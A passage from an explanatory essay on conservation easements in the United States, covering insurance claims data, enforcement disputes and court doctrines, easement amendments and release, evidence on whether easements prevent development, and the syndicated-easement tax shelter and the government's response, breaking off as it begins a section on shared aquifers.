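Between March 2013 and October 2025, Terrafirma paid more than $9.2 million toward over 350 disputes. The Land Trust Alliance says Terrafirma loses about 1 percent of its cases. Five disputes exceeded Terrafirma's $500,000 limit, and in one of them the limit influenced a trust's decision to settle for less than its damages.

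Terrafirma's records are also the best recent evidence on how often disputes arise. Claims rose nearly ninefold, from 1.9 per thousand insured parcels in 2013 to 16.7 in 2024. Claims that cost more than $5,000 to resolve rose more slowly, from 0.5 per thousand parcels in 2013 to 1.4 in 2022. Rissman and Butsic found one major dispute for every 279 easements, or 3.6 per thousand, over the whole history of the trusts they surveyed. At the 2022 rate, insured trusts would reach that total in less than three years. The comparison is rough because Terrafirma also insures land that trusts own outright, and because inflation would have pushed the cost of a $4,000 dispute in 2000 above $5,000 by 2022. Still, serious disputes seem to have become more common.

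### The violations nobody counts

Trusts have learned to notify the insurer early, and many of these notices lead to nothing further, so the ninefold rise in claims does not mean that owners break their easements nine times as often. The Land Trust Alliance's *Tips from Terrafirma* (2025) counts more than 3,400 claims over thirteen years, about ten times the number of disputes that Terrafirma has helped pay for.

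All these figures come from holders, who can report only the violations they find. Imagine two trusts with 100 easements each and ten violations each. The first monitors carefully and finds eight, while the second has a volunteer drive past and finds two. In a survey, the first trust would appear to have four times as many violations. If the second trust then hired better staff, its reported violations would rise even if the owners' behavior had not changed.

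The true violation rate could be anywhere above the detected rate. To estimate it, someone other than the holders would have to inspect a random sample of easements and compare what they found with the deeds and baseline reports. The Land Trust Alliance scheduled the results of a new national survey for fall 2026 (*About the Census*), but a census of land trusts would also rely on what the holders detected. Rissman and Butsic caution that their data cover only the disputes that trusts chose to pursue at significant expense, and they call for research into the disputes that trusts let go.

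### When the land changes hands

Of the 25 major easement disputes in Rissman and Butsic's survey, 16 involved a later owner, someone who had bought or inherited land already under an easement. Up to 2025, Terrafirma had covered 147 claims against later owners, 43 against original owners, and 124 against third parties such as trespassing neighbors. Later owners therefore also accounted for most of its claims against landowners, about three-quarters.

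Later owners are probably more likely than original owners to break an easement, but these numbers do not prove it, because neither source reports how much of the land had changed hands. If later owners held 64 percent of the easement land in the 2008 survey, their 64 percent share of the disputes would simply match their share of the land. If they held only a third of it, they were about three and a half times as likely as original owners to end up in a major dispute. The second case is more plausible because many easements were still fairly new in 2008.

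Disputes with the original owners, who granted the easements, can be expensive too. The Land Trust Alliance recalls that such expensive disputes were unheard of when Terrafirma began. By 2025, disputes with original owners cost an average of $36,841 each, compared with $26,105 for disputes with later owners.

A later owner can pressure a holder without violating the easement. In another of Rissman and Butsic's cases, a local trust bought an easement over a 2,000-acre ranch, and the ranching family then sold the land to a buyer whom everyone involved had approved. A few years later, the buyer asked the trust to allow a road across the ranch to a neighboring parcel where he planned a subdivision. The trust refused because the easement did not allow the road and the road would have been worth millions of dollars to him. He tried to win over the trust's board members one at a time, and when that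 failed, he sold the ranch.

The next owner wanted a much larger house. When the trust turned it down, he asked to have the easement moved to a more lenient holder, which he had heard another landowner nearby had managed to do. The trust refused again, and he was furious. Its director told the researchers that "just because you say no doesn't mean the conversation stops." A year later the owner came back with plans for a smaller house that seemed to comply. By then the trust had spent $15,000 on the ranch, including a session in which a psychologist taught the board how to handle aggressive landowners.

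### When a trust decides to do nothing

Land trust staff told Rissman and Butsic that before pursuing a violation, they weigh what enforcement would cost, what they could expect to win and how far they are willing to push. One said that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with."

Their finances help explain this. The median trust in the survey had an annual budget of $60,000 and one and a half employees, and 37 percent of the trusts relied entirely on volunteers. The average major dispute would have cost 63 percent of that budget. Trusts are supposed to cover such expenses from a stewardship endowment, a fund invested to pay for monitoring and defense, but 64 percent of those surveyed had none.

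Yet money was only part of the explanation. The trusts that would have considered suing with more money did not have noticeably smaller budgets or endowments per property than other trusts that had faced a challenge. Staff also worried about their relations with landowners and about political support. A land trust needs owners to sign new easements, and some may hesitate after watching it sue a neighbor.

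A trust can sensibly decide against spending $15,000 on lawyers to remove a $2,000 shed. But other owners notice, and their doubts about enforcement lower q, the chance of enforcement after detection in the compliance condition. The farmer's $5 million sanction was just enough when q was two in five. If owners come to believe that the trust acts on only one detected violation in ten, the sanction would have to be $20 million. A sanction of $2.5 million is enough if insurance lets the trust act on four in five.

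A land trust can protect itself to some extent by responding to every violation, as the Land Trust Alliance recommends, without suing over each one. A letter about an unauthorized shed costs almost nothing, preserves the trust's legal rights and shows the owner that the trust is watching. But it would not stop an owner who has laid a foundation in protected woods, since he stands to make a large profit and may ignore letters until a judge orders him to stop. The trust would have to pay the upfront costs of suing him and risk its reputation with other landowners, while neighbors who want the land left open would pay nothing. Even a well-funded trust may therefore sue less often than those neighbors would like.

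## Who holds the land trust to account, and who may change or end an easement?

Suppose the land trust photographs the foundation in the wood but does nothing while the owner finishes his house, or agrees to redraw the easement to exclude the house. Either way, the public loses part of the wood, and the trust, which had the clearest right to object, has given up that right.

### Who else can sue

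The farmer could have guarded against this when she signed. The Uniform Conservation Easement Act lets a deed give a "third-party right of enforcement" to a government body or charity that could have held the easement but does not. If she had named the state wildlife agency, the agency itself could now sue the owner. A deed can also name two holders. McLaughlin describes how the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia land trust, put an easement on land it owned, made itself and a quasi-state agency joint holders, and then sold the land. A buyer who wanted the easement released would have to persuade both holders.

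If the deed names nobody besides the land trust, state law determines who can hold the trust to account and who may change or end the easement. The rules below come from McLaughlin and from Jay's *Enforcing Perpetual Conservation Easements Against Third-Party Violators*.

| State | Who may go to court besides the holder |
|---|---|
| Mississippi | The attorney general and the state wildlife department |
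| Rhode Island | The attorney general |
| Connecticut | The attorney general and the landowner |
| Colorado | The person who donated the easement |
| Pennsylvania | Owners of coal rights, to protect their minerals |

Pennsylvania's rule helps people who may want the easement weakened. The state also bars holders from enforcing an easement against coal operations that predate it.

An attorney general may have a claim against the land trust as well as the owner. Charities must use a gift for the purpose the donor specified, and attorneys general can enforce that duty for the public. McLaughlin argues that the same law covers donated easements, as the drafters of the Uniform Act expected. If so, the owner could not defend against a lawsuit just by showing the trust's written consent, because the trust may have had no right to give it.

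*Hicks v. Dowd* (2007) shows how much can depend on the attorney general. A Wyoming county held an easement over a ranch and agreed to give it back to the ranch's owners after a company planned to drill for gas there. A local resident sued to undo the deal. The Wyoming Supreme Court held that he had no standing, since enforcing a charitable trust for the public was the attorney general's job. The attorney general later sued, and the case ended in 2010 with an agreed judgment that restored the easement. If the attorney general had not been interested, the resident would have had no other way to challenge the deal.

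An attorney general can also approve a bad arrangement. In 2001 the Birmingham Water Works Board settled a dispute with Alabama's attorney general by promising to put a permanent easement on land it owned. In 2017, with the attorney general's consent, it created an easement and made itself the holder. Two conservation groups objected. In *Cahaba Riverkeeper v. Water Works Board of Birmingham* (2022), the state's supreme court applied the doctrine of merger and ruled that the Board had not kept its promise, partly because the owner would otherwise be its own enforcer.

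McLaughlin finds that reason unpersuasive because the attorney general could have enforced the easement. But the attorney general had already approved the arrangement the groups were challenging. The court's worry seems justified here, even if merger is a clumsy way to deal with it.

Donors and neighbors have stronger personal reasons to act. A donor usually cares about the land, but she will eventually die, and her heirs may be the people who want to build. Neighbors may see a new foundation months before a monitor does. But Serkin points out that protecting land can raise the value of nearby houses, partly by limiting the supply of new ones. A neighbor with standing might therefore sue to stop a harmless barn or a change that would help wildlife. States that don't let neighbors sue avoid such lawsuits, but they also shut out the people most likely to notice when a trust has stopped doing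 its job.

### When the holder has waited too long

If the trust does want the house removed but acts four years late, the owner may plead laches, which bars a claim if the claimant delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the owner. He may also plead estoppel, which protects someone who was harmed by relying on another party's conduct, such as a monitor's remark that everything looked fine. A limitation period, which is a deadline for suing set by statute, can defeat a late claim even if the delay did no harm.

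In *Feduniak v. California Coastal Commission* (2007), a couple had paid $13 million for a house in Pebble Beach, partly because they liked its private three-hole golf course. Earlier owners had given a local nonprofit an easement in return for a state permit to build the house. The easement required native dune plants where the golf course was. It was in the public records, but the sellers had not mentioned it and the title company had missed it.

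The California Coastal Commission, the state agency that issued the permit, did nothing about the golf course for eighteen years, although its members and staff had visited places from which the course was clearly visible. Soon after the couple bought the house, the nonprofit told the Commission about the violation, and the Commission ordered the couple to remove the course.

The appeals court upheld the order. It found that the Commission had not known of the violation and could not keep checking every property when it issued about 1,000 permits a year. The couple could not reasonably read its silence as consent, since a small staff explained the silence just as well. Restoring the dunes would cost the couple about $100,000, which they could try to recover from the sellers and the title company. The court accepted that the golf course was a real loss to them, but gave more weight to the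 public's interest in the coast.

The owner in *Weston Forest and Trail Association v. Fishman* (2006) was less sympathetic, because she knew that a Massachusetts land trust held an easement over most of her eight acres. Her surveyor drew two plans that marked the restricted area, then a third that left out its boundary and put a new barn inside it. By the time the trust objected, she had reportedly spent more than $300,000 on the barn. The trust's treasurer had visited the property several times during construction as chair of the town's conservation commission, and had said nothing about it. The appeals court held that neither laches nor estoppel could stop the trust, because a charity enforcing an easement protects a public right just as a government does.

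McLaughlin wants other courts to follow this reasoning. Judges developed the ordinary rules for easements largely to settle private disputes, such as those over shared driveways, but a conservation easement has to benefit the public. If a court throws out a late claim, the public loses the protected land because of the trust's mistake. McLaughlin adds that owners would play an "enforcement lottery", building first and hoping that an overworked trust would notice too late.

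Massachusetts's highest court had taken a similar view in *Bennett v. Commissioner of Food and Agriculture* (1991). The state had paid $291,000 for an easement over 250 acres of farmland, and later owners wanted to build a hilltop house with a 3,000-foot driveway. The state refused and suggested five other sites. The owners argued that the restriction could not bind them under common law. The court held that the old rules against easements in gross did not apply where the public was the beneficiary and the restriction served a purpose the legislature had endorsed.

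McLaughlin's argument is convincing for an owner who knew about the easement, but it is harder on buyers like the couple in Pebble Beach, who did nothing wrong. Immunity from laches also removes one of the penalties for a neglectful holder. In the compliance condition, it raises q, the chance that a detected breach leads to enforcement, but gives the trust less reason to raise p, the chance of detecting a breach. Terrafirma's refusal to pay for old, unaddressed problems may have to provide that incentive instead.

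The argument also does not overcome limitation periods. Judges created laches and estoppel and can decline to apply them, but they have less freedom to ignore a deadline set by a legislature. When McLaughlin wrote in 2022, only New York's easement statute expressly ruled out laches and estoppel. A trust in another state would be unwise to rely on the public interest to excuse its delay.

### How often trusts change easements

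A trust can also weaken an easement openly, by agreeing to change it. An amendment alters the easement's terms. Extinguishment ends the easement on some or all of the land. In a swap, the trust releases restricted land in exchange for a restriction on other land. In condemnation, the government takes property for a public use, such as a road, and pays compensation, whether or not the owner and the trust agree.

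If the trust and the owner sign an "amendment" that removes ten acres from the easement, they have extinguished it on those ten acres, despite the label. The Land Trust Alliance (2014) counted such cases as terminations in its survey of the 847 member trusts that held easements. The 409 trusts that completed the survey held most of the country's land-trust easements, about 27,500 in all.

The land trusts reported 2,093 amendments, equal to 7.6 percent of their easements. The share of easements ever amended is lower if trusts amended some more than once. Original grantors requested more than half of the amendments made since 2006, and later owners requested about a fifth.

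Most of the changes seem to have been harmless or helpful. Trusts gave the main reason for 1,262 amendments made since 2006:

| Main purpose of the amendment | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct an error or omission | 319 |
| Add land | 268 |
| Add provisions that strengthen the easement | 154 |
| Remove rights the owner had reserved | 144 |
| Clarify or update the wording | 138 |
| Move a building site or other reserved right | 93 |
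| Resolve a violation | 52 |
| Reduce restrictions or expand a reserved right | 19 |
| Other changes | 75 |

Only 1.5 percent openly loosened the easement. Trusts also reported refusing 164 requests, most often because the change would have harmed the easement's conservation purpose.

These are the trusts' own descriptions, however. Moving a building site can protect a stream or give the owner a better view, and resolving a violation can mean letting a forbidden house stay. Since 2006 the trusts had taken amendments to court only 15 times and asked an attorney general for approval 68 times, including 29 times in New Hampshire, where state law treats perpetual easements as charitable trusts. Another 20 amendments followed a legal judgment or settlement. Even if none of these overlap, more than nine in ten amendments had no such outside review.

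Trusts must report changes to their easements in public tax filings, but these filings often do not make clear what changed. The Land Trust Alliance also reviewed the filings and found that from 2008 to 2012 they listed 553 modifications, with no description for 30 percent of them and an unclear one for another 12 percent.

Ending an easement was much rarer. The trusts had released 35 easements entirely and 155 in part, covering about 4,600 acres, or 0.05 percent of their easement land. Of the releases since 2006, 51 percent happened because a government condemned the land or the parties settled to avoid condemnation. But the survey is more than a decade old, about half of the trusts did not complete it, and most of the easements were young. It is weak evidence of what will happen when the original reasons for an easement have disappeared.

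### A wood the salamanders have left

Suppose the farmer gave her easement mainly to protect a salamander that lives in the wood and needs cool, damp ground. Fifty years later the climate has warmed and the salamanders survive only farther north. A builder offers $3 million for the farm if someone can remove the easement.

McLaughlin argues in *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements* that a court should decide whether to change or end an easement under cy pres. When the purpose of a charitable gift has failed, this doctrine from charitable trust law lets a court redirect the gift to a purpose as close as possible to the original.

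The court would first ask whether protecting the wood for its stated purpose had become "impossible or impracticable". If the deed protects "wildlife habitat", the purpose may still be achievable, because other animals have probably moved in. If it protects only the salamander, the purpose has failed. The court would then ask whether the farmer had a general wish to support conservation or cared only about this project. Under the traditional doctrine, a court can redirect the gift only if it finds that general wish.

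Finally, the court would choose a substitute. If the farmer had been especially attached to this wood, and the wood could still serve another conservation purpose, the court could keep the easement and change its purpose, perhaps to protecting the birds that live there now. Otherwise, the court could end the easement, allow the sale, and have the trust spend its share of the proceeds on salamander habitat farther north.

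The trust's share could be large. Federal rules for deductible easements generally set it by the easement's share of the land's value at the time of the gift. The farmer's easement was worth $400,000 of the farm's $1,000,000, so the trust would receive

**40% × $3,000,000 = $1,200,000**

McLaughlin's approach fits those rules, which require a deed to let only a court extinguish the easement, and only if it finds continued conservation use impossible or impractical. It also leaves the decision to a judge, who would not share the $3 million as the owner and the trust would. But species rarely leave all at once. If a few salamanders remain, a court might refuse to act for another twenty years while builders buy up the northern woods where the trust should have been spending its money.

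Morriss rejects McLaughlin's approach as more regulation that would make easements even harder to adapt. He also warns against leaving change to occasional court battles. In 1922, the art collector Albert Barnes created a foundation for his collection and put strict rules on it. Morriss recounts how the foundation eventually escaped every one of them.

His alternative draws on financial centers such as Jersey, in the Channel Islands, which compete for families who want to tie up their wealth for generations. These families need rules that will last but can be adapted to events nobody foresaw. English judges once had a broad power to undo a trustee's decision if the trustee had overlooked something important. As the English courts cut back that power, Jersey wrote a version of it into a statute in 2013 to keep its trust law attractive. Morriss would like a similar rule to let courts correct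 an easement whose makers had failed to consider a change such as a warmer climate, as long as the court protected other people's expectations.

He would also let the courts of one state govern easements on land in another. Vermont might specialize in forests and Florida in wetlands, and each would want a reputation for good judgment. Insurance already works this way for some groups that insure their own members, including Terrafirma. Once licensed in one state, such a group can operate in all of them.

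The comparison with insurance is imperfect because the members of an insurance group suffer if they choose a state with poor rules, which gives them reason to choose well. If the farm's owner and the land trust choose a lenient state, the public suffers. Competition might still work if the farmer, who wanted the wood to last, chose the state when she signed and nobody could change that choice later. If the choice could be changed, states could compete to approve releases.

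For the salamander wood, Morriss's approach would probably be quicker than McLaughlin's. If the owner and the trust agreed to sell, an experienced court could approve the deal and the trust could soon buy land in the north. But both parties before the court would want the money, so the court would need someone independent to count the salamanders, and competition between states does not provide one.

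Serkin's proposal concerns towns that give away easements over their own land, as Marlboro, Vermont, planned to do on its mountain. A later town government can already end such an easement by condemning it and paying for it. In Serkin's example, the development rights were worth $800,000 when the town gave them up and are now worth $8 million. Under the usual rule, the town must pay $8 million if courts value an easement by the development it prevents.

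He would keep that rule for a small, stable town whose voters clearly supported the easement. But a temporary majority or a well-organized interest group may have pushed the easement through, especially in a large or fast-changing city. In that case he would let the later government pay the original value plus interest if that were cheaper. With 3 percent interest over thirty years, it would owe about $1.9 million instead of $8 million. This would make some commitments cheaper to break, but he does not want the price so low that governments have a reason to seek out protected land to build on.

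If the town had owned the salamander wood, this system would at least make it consider how badly it wanted houses there, and the trust would receive money to spend elsewhere. But the price depends on what a builder would pay and on the politics of the original decision, so the town would owe the same amount whether or not the wood had any salamanders. Serkin notes that many states have restricted condemnation for private development since a controversial Supreme Court decision in 2005, so the town might not be able to use it for housing.

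A simpler answer is an easement that expires. If the farmer had granted hers for fifty years, the trust could have let it lapse and spent its money farther north without having to prove anything in court. But she would have lost her federal tax deduction, and McLaughlin notes that most land trusts accept only perpetual easements. North Dakota is unusual among the states in limiting easements to 99 years.

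Expiry works badly if the salamanders are still there, because the trust would have to buy a new easement after the town's growth had raised the price. The farmer could instead have given the trust an option to renew for another fifty years at a price fixed in advance. The trust would renew only if the wood was still worth protecting.

An owner would want more money at the start for such an option, because the trust would be most likely to use it when the land had become valuable. The trust would also need the renewal price in cash when the option came due. Many trusts have budgets well under $100,000 a year, so one could lose a wood that still had salamanders because it had not raised the money in time. That would be worse than protecting a wood for too long after its salamanders had gone, since a trust can still release that wood later, but a wood cleared for housing is unlikely to be restored.

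## Do easements protect land, and what do public subsidies do to them?

A land trust can enforce an easement perfectly without changing what happens to the land. If the farm were forty miles from town, in a county that loses people every year, nobody would build houses there even without an easement. The trust would still visit each spring, find no new houses and record another year of full compliance.

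A restriction's additionality is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. *Evaluating Conservation Effectiveness and Adaptation in Dynamic Landscapes* (Rissman 2011) distinguishes an easement's outputs (the signed easement), outcomes (changes in what the owner does) and impacts (changes in the condition of the land or its wildlife). Land trusts often count every acre under easement as "saved", which measures only outputs. If a trust holds easements over 10,000 acres and builders would otherwise have developed 300 of them by now, it has saved 300 acres so far.

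### Finding a comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the farm without its easement, so researchers estimate it by matching. For each protected parcel, they look for an unprotected one with a similar size, slope, distance from the city and local income. They then compare how much land builders developed in each group over the following years. If builders developed 4 percent of the unprotected land and 1 percent of the protected land, researchers would estimate that protection prevented three-quarters of the development that would otherwise have happened.

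Some studies add a second step, known as difference-in-differences. They measure the gap between the two groups before the easements began and subtract it from the gap afterward. Otherwise they would attribute to the easements any difference that already existed.

Kolarik, Cattau and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation easements target high quality lands but do not increase their quality*, show how much this second step can matter. They used annual satellite maps to study about 500 easements in the mountains of Idaho and Montana. In a simple comparison, development was 41 percent less likely on land under an easement than on other private land, but it had already been 39 percent less likely on the same land before the easements were signed. After accounting for that earlier difference, the best estimate of the easements' effect was a 6 percent reduction, with a plausible range from 76 percent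 less development to 278 percent more. The range is wide enough that the easements may still have had a substantial effect, but most of the 41 percent difference came from the choice of land.

Matching also cannot account for owners' intentions. Two farms on the same road may look identical on a map even though one owner is about to sell to a builder and the other never would. The second owner is more likely to sign an easement, so even a careful comparison probably attributes to the easement some protection that is due to her preferences.

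### Where easements have made a difference

Some of the most favorable evidence comes from Massachusetts. *Voluntary, permanent land protection reduces forest loss and development* (Nolte, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) matched parcels that gained protection between 1985 and 2006 with similar unprotected ones and followed both until 2012. It estimates that protection reduced development by 83 percent and forest loss by 55 percent, with margins of error of about 30 percentage points.

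These figures combine easements with land that governments and charities bought outright. For easements held by nongovernmental groups, the researchers found no clear effect on forest loss. They also left out the first three years after protection, because some towns had accepted easements as part of new subdivisions and golf courses, where building and protection happened at the same time. That was reasonable, since they wanted to study protection independent of development, but the results therefore provide little evidence about easements of that kind.

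The Massachusetts study also helps explain why results differ so much between places. Builders developed very little protected land anywhere in the state, so the effect of protection depended on how quickly they developed similar unprotected land. Near cities, they developed an estimated 0.078 percent of that unprotected land a year, about ten times the rate in remote areas.

Northern Maine is an extreme case of low development pressure. Thompson, Kalinin and colleagues (2024), in *Do working forest easements work for conservation?*, studied 19 easements over about 2.1 million acres of commercial forest, using 33 years of satellite data and a difference-in-differences comparison. They estimate that the easements prevented about eight acres of forest loss a year, too few to distinguish reliably from measurement error. At least 12 of the 19 projects received public money, more than $50 million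 in total. If the easements saved eight acres a year for twenty years, the public would have paid over $300,000 per acre saved. That figure doesn't account for other benefits, such as access for hikers, or for any forest saved later.

Many of the Maine easements also focused on preventing building, although few people wanted to build there and heavy logging was damaging the forests. Logging increased under the easements by 0.37 percent of the forest area a year relative to similar land, but the increase disappears if each easement counts equally regardless of size. Under the stricter half of the easements, logging fell by 0.66 percent of the area a year. The number of strict easements was small, but the result makes sense because an easement that permits heavy logging gives the owner no reason to log less.

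A large study of The Nature Conservancy's land was also discouraging for easements. In *Understanding variation in impacts from private protected areas across regions*, Hagen, Nolte and colleagues (2024) compared 3,179 protected parcels in the Mid-Atlantic, the Northeast and California with similar unprotected land from 1988 to 2016. Overall, they found no evidence that protection had prevented the loss of natural land. Land the Conservancy had bought did better than comparable land, but land under its easements did not, except where partner organizations had acquired the parcels. Several of the researchers worked for the Conservancy, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The difference may be because an organization has more choice over the land it buys than over the easements owners offer it.

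### Why quiet land gets protected

An easement on land that nobody wants to build on is easy to arrange, because the owner gives up little and the trust gets more acres for its money, often in larger blocks. A trust with $400,000 could buy an easement on one farm at the edge of town, or easements on eight remote farms for $50,000 each. The eight farms would look better in its annual report, even if the single farm were the only one a builder wanted.

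Land trusts do not always choose land this way. *Interacting Social and Environmental Predictors for the Spatial Distribution of Conservation Lands* finds that easements in Appalachia are more common near cities, at low elevations and on productive farmland. Helm and colleagues also find that American easements tend to cover land that is more likely than average to lose its natural cover or farmland. This is compatible with the results from Idaho and Montana, because easement land can face more pressure than the national average, which includes deserts and mountainsides, and still face less than neighboring land.

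These studies also cover a few decades at most, while easements generally last forever. A trust that waits until builders arrive has to pay for the land's new development value, so it can make sense to protect land early. Thompson and colleagues suggest that power lines, wind farms and solar projects may bring pressure to Maine that nobody expected when the owners signed. But a trust could defend an easement on almost any remote land by saying that pressure may come later, and it might be decades before anyone could show that the trust was wrong.

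### Houses across the road

Preventing houses on the farm may not reduce the number built in the town, because the builder may buy the field across the road instead. The easement may even make that field more attractive by guaranteeing its view. If the easement prevents ten houses on the farm but four of them are built across the road, the town has only six fewer houses. This is a local form of leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to places the restriction does not cover.

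Nolte and colleagues tested whether protecting land displaces development onto nearby parcels. They studied 29,296 unprotected parcels in Massachusetts that had gained protected land within 200 meters, and found that these lost no more forest or open land than similar parcels without new protection nearby. But they cite earlier work that found faster development near protected land in two of three American counties, and another study that found protected open space changed where subdivisions were built within a neighborhood. Displacement therefore seems to depend on the place. The Massachusetts study also could not detect builders moving to the next town, because it only looked for effects within 200 meters.

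### What the tax deduction pays for

The federal deduction is based on the market value the owner gives up, so in principle it should be small for restrictions that make no difference. Buyers will not pay much for the right to build where nobody wants to live, so an honest appraiser might value an easement on a remote farm at $10,000. The appraisal is therefore the main safeguard against subsidizing restrictions that change nothing. It is incomplete because an owner who would never have built gets the same deduction as a neighbor who was about to sell.

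The design of a subsidy can also affect which properties owners offer. Some states give easement donors a credit against their state taxes, and a few let them sell it. A farmer who receives a $100,000 credit but owes only $3,000 a year in state tax can use little of it. If she can sell it to a richer taxpayer for $85,000, she has a much stronger reason to sign. Helm and colleagues estimate that credits owners could not sell increased the number of easements from high-income donors by 34 percent and had no effect on low-income donors. Letting owners sell the credits closed most of that gap and shifted farm and ranch easements toward land under 7 percent more pressure. However, the paper also cites research from Virginia that linked more generous credits to lower-quality conservation.

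All these subsidies depend on honest appraisals, but the parties to a donation have little reason to insist on them. A town that buys an easement has reason to check the appraisal because it overpays if the value is too high, whereas a land trust that receives an easement as a gift pays nothing regardless of the appraised value.

### How a syndicated easement works

In a syndicated conservation easement, a promoter sells investors shares in a piece of land so that they can split the tax deduction for restricting its use. Suppose a promoter buys 200 acres of pine forest for $1 million, puts the land into a partnership, and sells shares to 100 investors for $40,000 each, raising $4 million.

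Next, an appraiser decides that the forest could become a luxury resort and is worth $20.5 million. Under an easement, it would be worth $500,000. The partnership gives the easement to a land trust and claims a deduction of $20 million, or $200,000 for each investor. At the top federal tax rate of 37 percent, each investor saves

**37% × $200,000 = $74,000**

Each investor paid $40,000, so the profit is $34,000 even if the land never earns anything. The promoter has $3 million left after buying the land, to cover costs and profit. The partnership had just bought the unrestricted land for $1 million, so the easement was worth about $500,000. The government loses $7.4 million in tax, which means the public has paid almost fifteen times what the easement is worth.

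The appraisal in this example is about 20 times the purchase price. Helm and colleagues say indefensible appraisals of 10 to 20 times the price are typical of these deals.

Everyone who has to approve the easement gains from it. The investors make a profit. The appraiser earns a fee and may get more work from the promoter, much as an auditor depends on the firm it audits. The land trust adds 200 acres to its total and may receive a contribution toward monitoring. If it asked whether anyone would really build a resort there, it could lose the gift to a trust that didn't ask. They all gain as much from a worthless restriction as from a valuable one, while taxpayers bear the cost and have no say in the approval.

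An easement can be a valid restriction even when its claimed value is inflated. Two partnerships near Atlanta bought forested properties for $500,000 and $198,000, then claimed nearly $30 million in tax deductions for easements on them. According to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Upholds Conservation Easement Deductions but Sustains Gross Overvaluation Penalties* (2026), the Tax Court accepted that the partnerships had made real gifts but rejected the values they claimed.

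### How the government responded

In 2017 the IRS issued a notice designating syndicated easements as "listed transactions", which participants must report to it. Promoters responded by urging Congress to make the IRS withdraw the notice or to limit its enforcement funding. In August 2020, a bipartisan Senate Finance Committee report compared the deals to a "Dollar Machine", in which promoters promised investors two dollars from the government for each dollar they paid. *Building Better Conservation Easements for America the Beautiful* (Burnett, Leshy and McLaughlin, 2021) cites the committee's estimate that the deals may have cost taxpayers more than $10 billion over eight years.

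Congress acted in December 2022. Under the new rule, a syndicated easement generally earns no deduction if the partnership claims more than 2.5 times what the investors paid for the land. The most an investor can now deduct for each dollar spent on land is therefore $2.50, which saves

**37% × $2.50 = $0.925**

Counting only federal tax savings, an investor who gets back less than a dollar for each dollar spent has little reason to join. The rule is also much easier to enforce than a ban on inflated appraisals, because the IRS needs to know what the land cost but doesn't have to prove what a resort would have been worth. Helm and colleagues conclude that this rule and the earlier measures have effectively ended syndication.

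Courts are still hearing cases about older deals. The Tax Court has allowed an average of about 6 percent of the deductions claimed and imposed a 40 percent penalty on the unpaid tax. Investors did far worse in some recent cases. In a 2025 case described by the accounting educator Western CPE, a partnership had bought land for $715,000 and claimed a $25.8 million deduction just over a year later. The court allowed $335,500. In February 2026 it cut another deduction from $115 million to $176,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tax Court Cuts $115 Million Easement Deduction to $176,000* (2026).

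Even in the $115 million case, the IRS failed to prove civil fraud, which would have carried a 75 percent penalty, according to National Law Review's *A Win on Fraud, a Warning on Valuation* (2026). But in March 2026, an appeals court upheld both the lower easement values and the penalties for two partnerships, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Appeals Court Affirms Tax Court’s $37 Million Easement Reduction* (2026).

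An investor in the pine forest who got the average result in court would keep a deduction of only $12,000. After repaying the rest of the tax savings and paying the penalty, the investor would have lost about $63,000, before interest and legal fees. The deal would still have made money on average if the chance of being caught was below about 35 percent, so the penalties deterred investors only if they expected the IRS to challenge a large share of these deals.

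In May 2026, the IRS (2026) offered many of the remaining partnerships easier terms. They would lose the whole charitable deduction but could deduct roughly what they had spent, and those that settled within 90 days would pay a 10 percent penalty. The investor in the pine forest would lose about $31,000, half as much as in court. Lenient settlements can encourage people to try the next tax shelter, although the 2022 rule makes it hard to repeat this one.

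The IRS had reason to compromise because it had more than 1,100 open easement cases, about 740 of them in the Tax Court, and earlier offers had settled only 405. *IRS to Open Office of Conservation Easements* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that roughly 1,100 cases were still pending in August, when the IRS announced the new office. The settlement letters were going out in stages, so that figure does not show whether the new offer had worked.

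Promoters have faced prison as well as penalties. In 2023 a federal jury convicted Jack Fisher and James Sinnott over a scheme that sold more than $1.3 billion in fraudulent deductions. They were sentenced to 25 and 23 years and have appealed. Investors have also begun suing the people who sold them these deals. Kelly (2026), in *Investors wins lawsuit against Atlanta B-D over tax shelter investment*, reports that investors won a lawsuit against a brokerage firm, possibly the first win of its kind.

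### Are a few promoters to blame?

Land trusts reply that a few promoters are responsible for the abuse and that ordinary donors should not suffer for it. Burnett and colleagues note that the Land Trust Alliance supported legislation against syndication.

The number of cases supports this reply. There are about 1,500 open and settled cases, equal to a little over 1 percent of the more than 130,000 easements in the national database in 2018. The comparison is rough, because some of the disputes concern historic buildings and the total leaves out cases that courts have already decided.

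Only a small fraction of easements are syndicated, but those accounted for about $6 billion in claimed deductions in 2016, more than all other donated easements combined.

There may have been few promoters. At a 37 percent tax rate, the $1.3 billion in deductions sold through Fisher and Sinnott's scheme would have cost the government about $480 million. About twenty schemes of that size would account for the $10 billion in the Senate estimate. But every deal also needed an appraiser to sign the valuation and a holder to accept the easement.

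Burnett and colleagues place much of the blame on the federal rules for holders, which do not require a holder to be independent of the donor or to have enough money or expertise to enforce an easement. They also note that abuses continued to spread after the Alliance created its accreditation program. Accredited trusts were not necessarily involved, since promoters could use trusts that had never applied, but the continued abuses show the limits of a voluntary program when a donor can choose a holder outside it.

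The deduction has problems besides syndication. Owners have claimed it for easements over private golf courses in gated communities and over strips of grass between houses. The 2022 limit also does not stop a single owner from overstating the value of land the family has held for decades.

Burnett and colleagues recommend that donated easements should have some of the safeguards the federal government uses when it buys easements. Its purchase programs generally set criteria for choosing land, minimum terms for the deed and rules for appraisals, and give the government a right to enforce easements that others hold. Similar rules for donations would require someone to check whether the remote farm needed protection before the public paid for it. They would also add paperwork for the farmer at the edge of town, even though her easement was worth what she claimed.

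## What changes when many users share one resource?

The easement on the farm at the edge of town keeps houses off that farm whether or not anyone else in the county signs one. Water is harder to protect this way. Suppose the farmer and seven neighbors irrigate from wells into the same aquifer, and the water table is falling. She gives a land trust an easement that forbids her to irrigate, which leaves 100 acre-feet a year in the ground (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). If her neighbors respond by pumping 70 acre-feet more, total pumping falls by only 30. The land trust would find no violation, because the easement doesn't bind the neighbors.

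An aquifer is a common-pool resource. Ostrom (2005) defines such resources by two features. It is difficult to keep users out, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems usually qualify. The view over the farm does not, because a neighbor who enjoys it leaves just as much for everyone else.

### What restraint costs and who gains

Suppose each of n users can hold back at a cost of c, and that holding back is worth b to every user, including the one who does it. The users have a problem when

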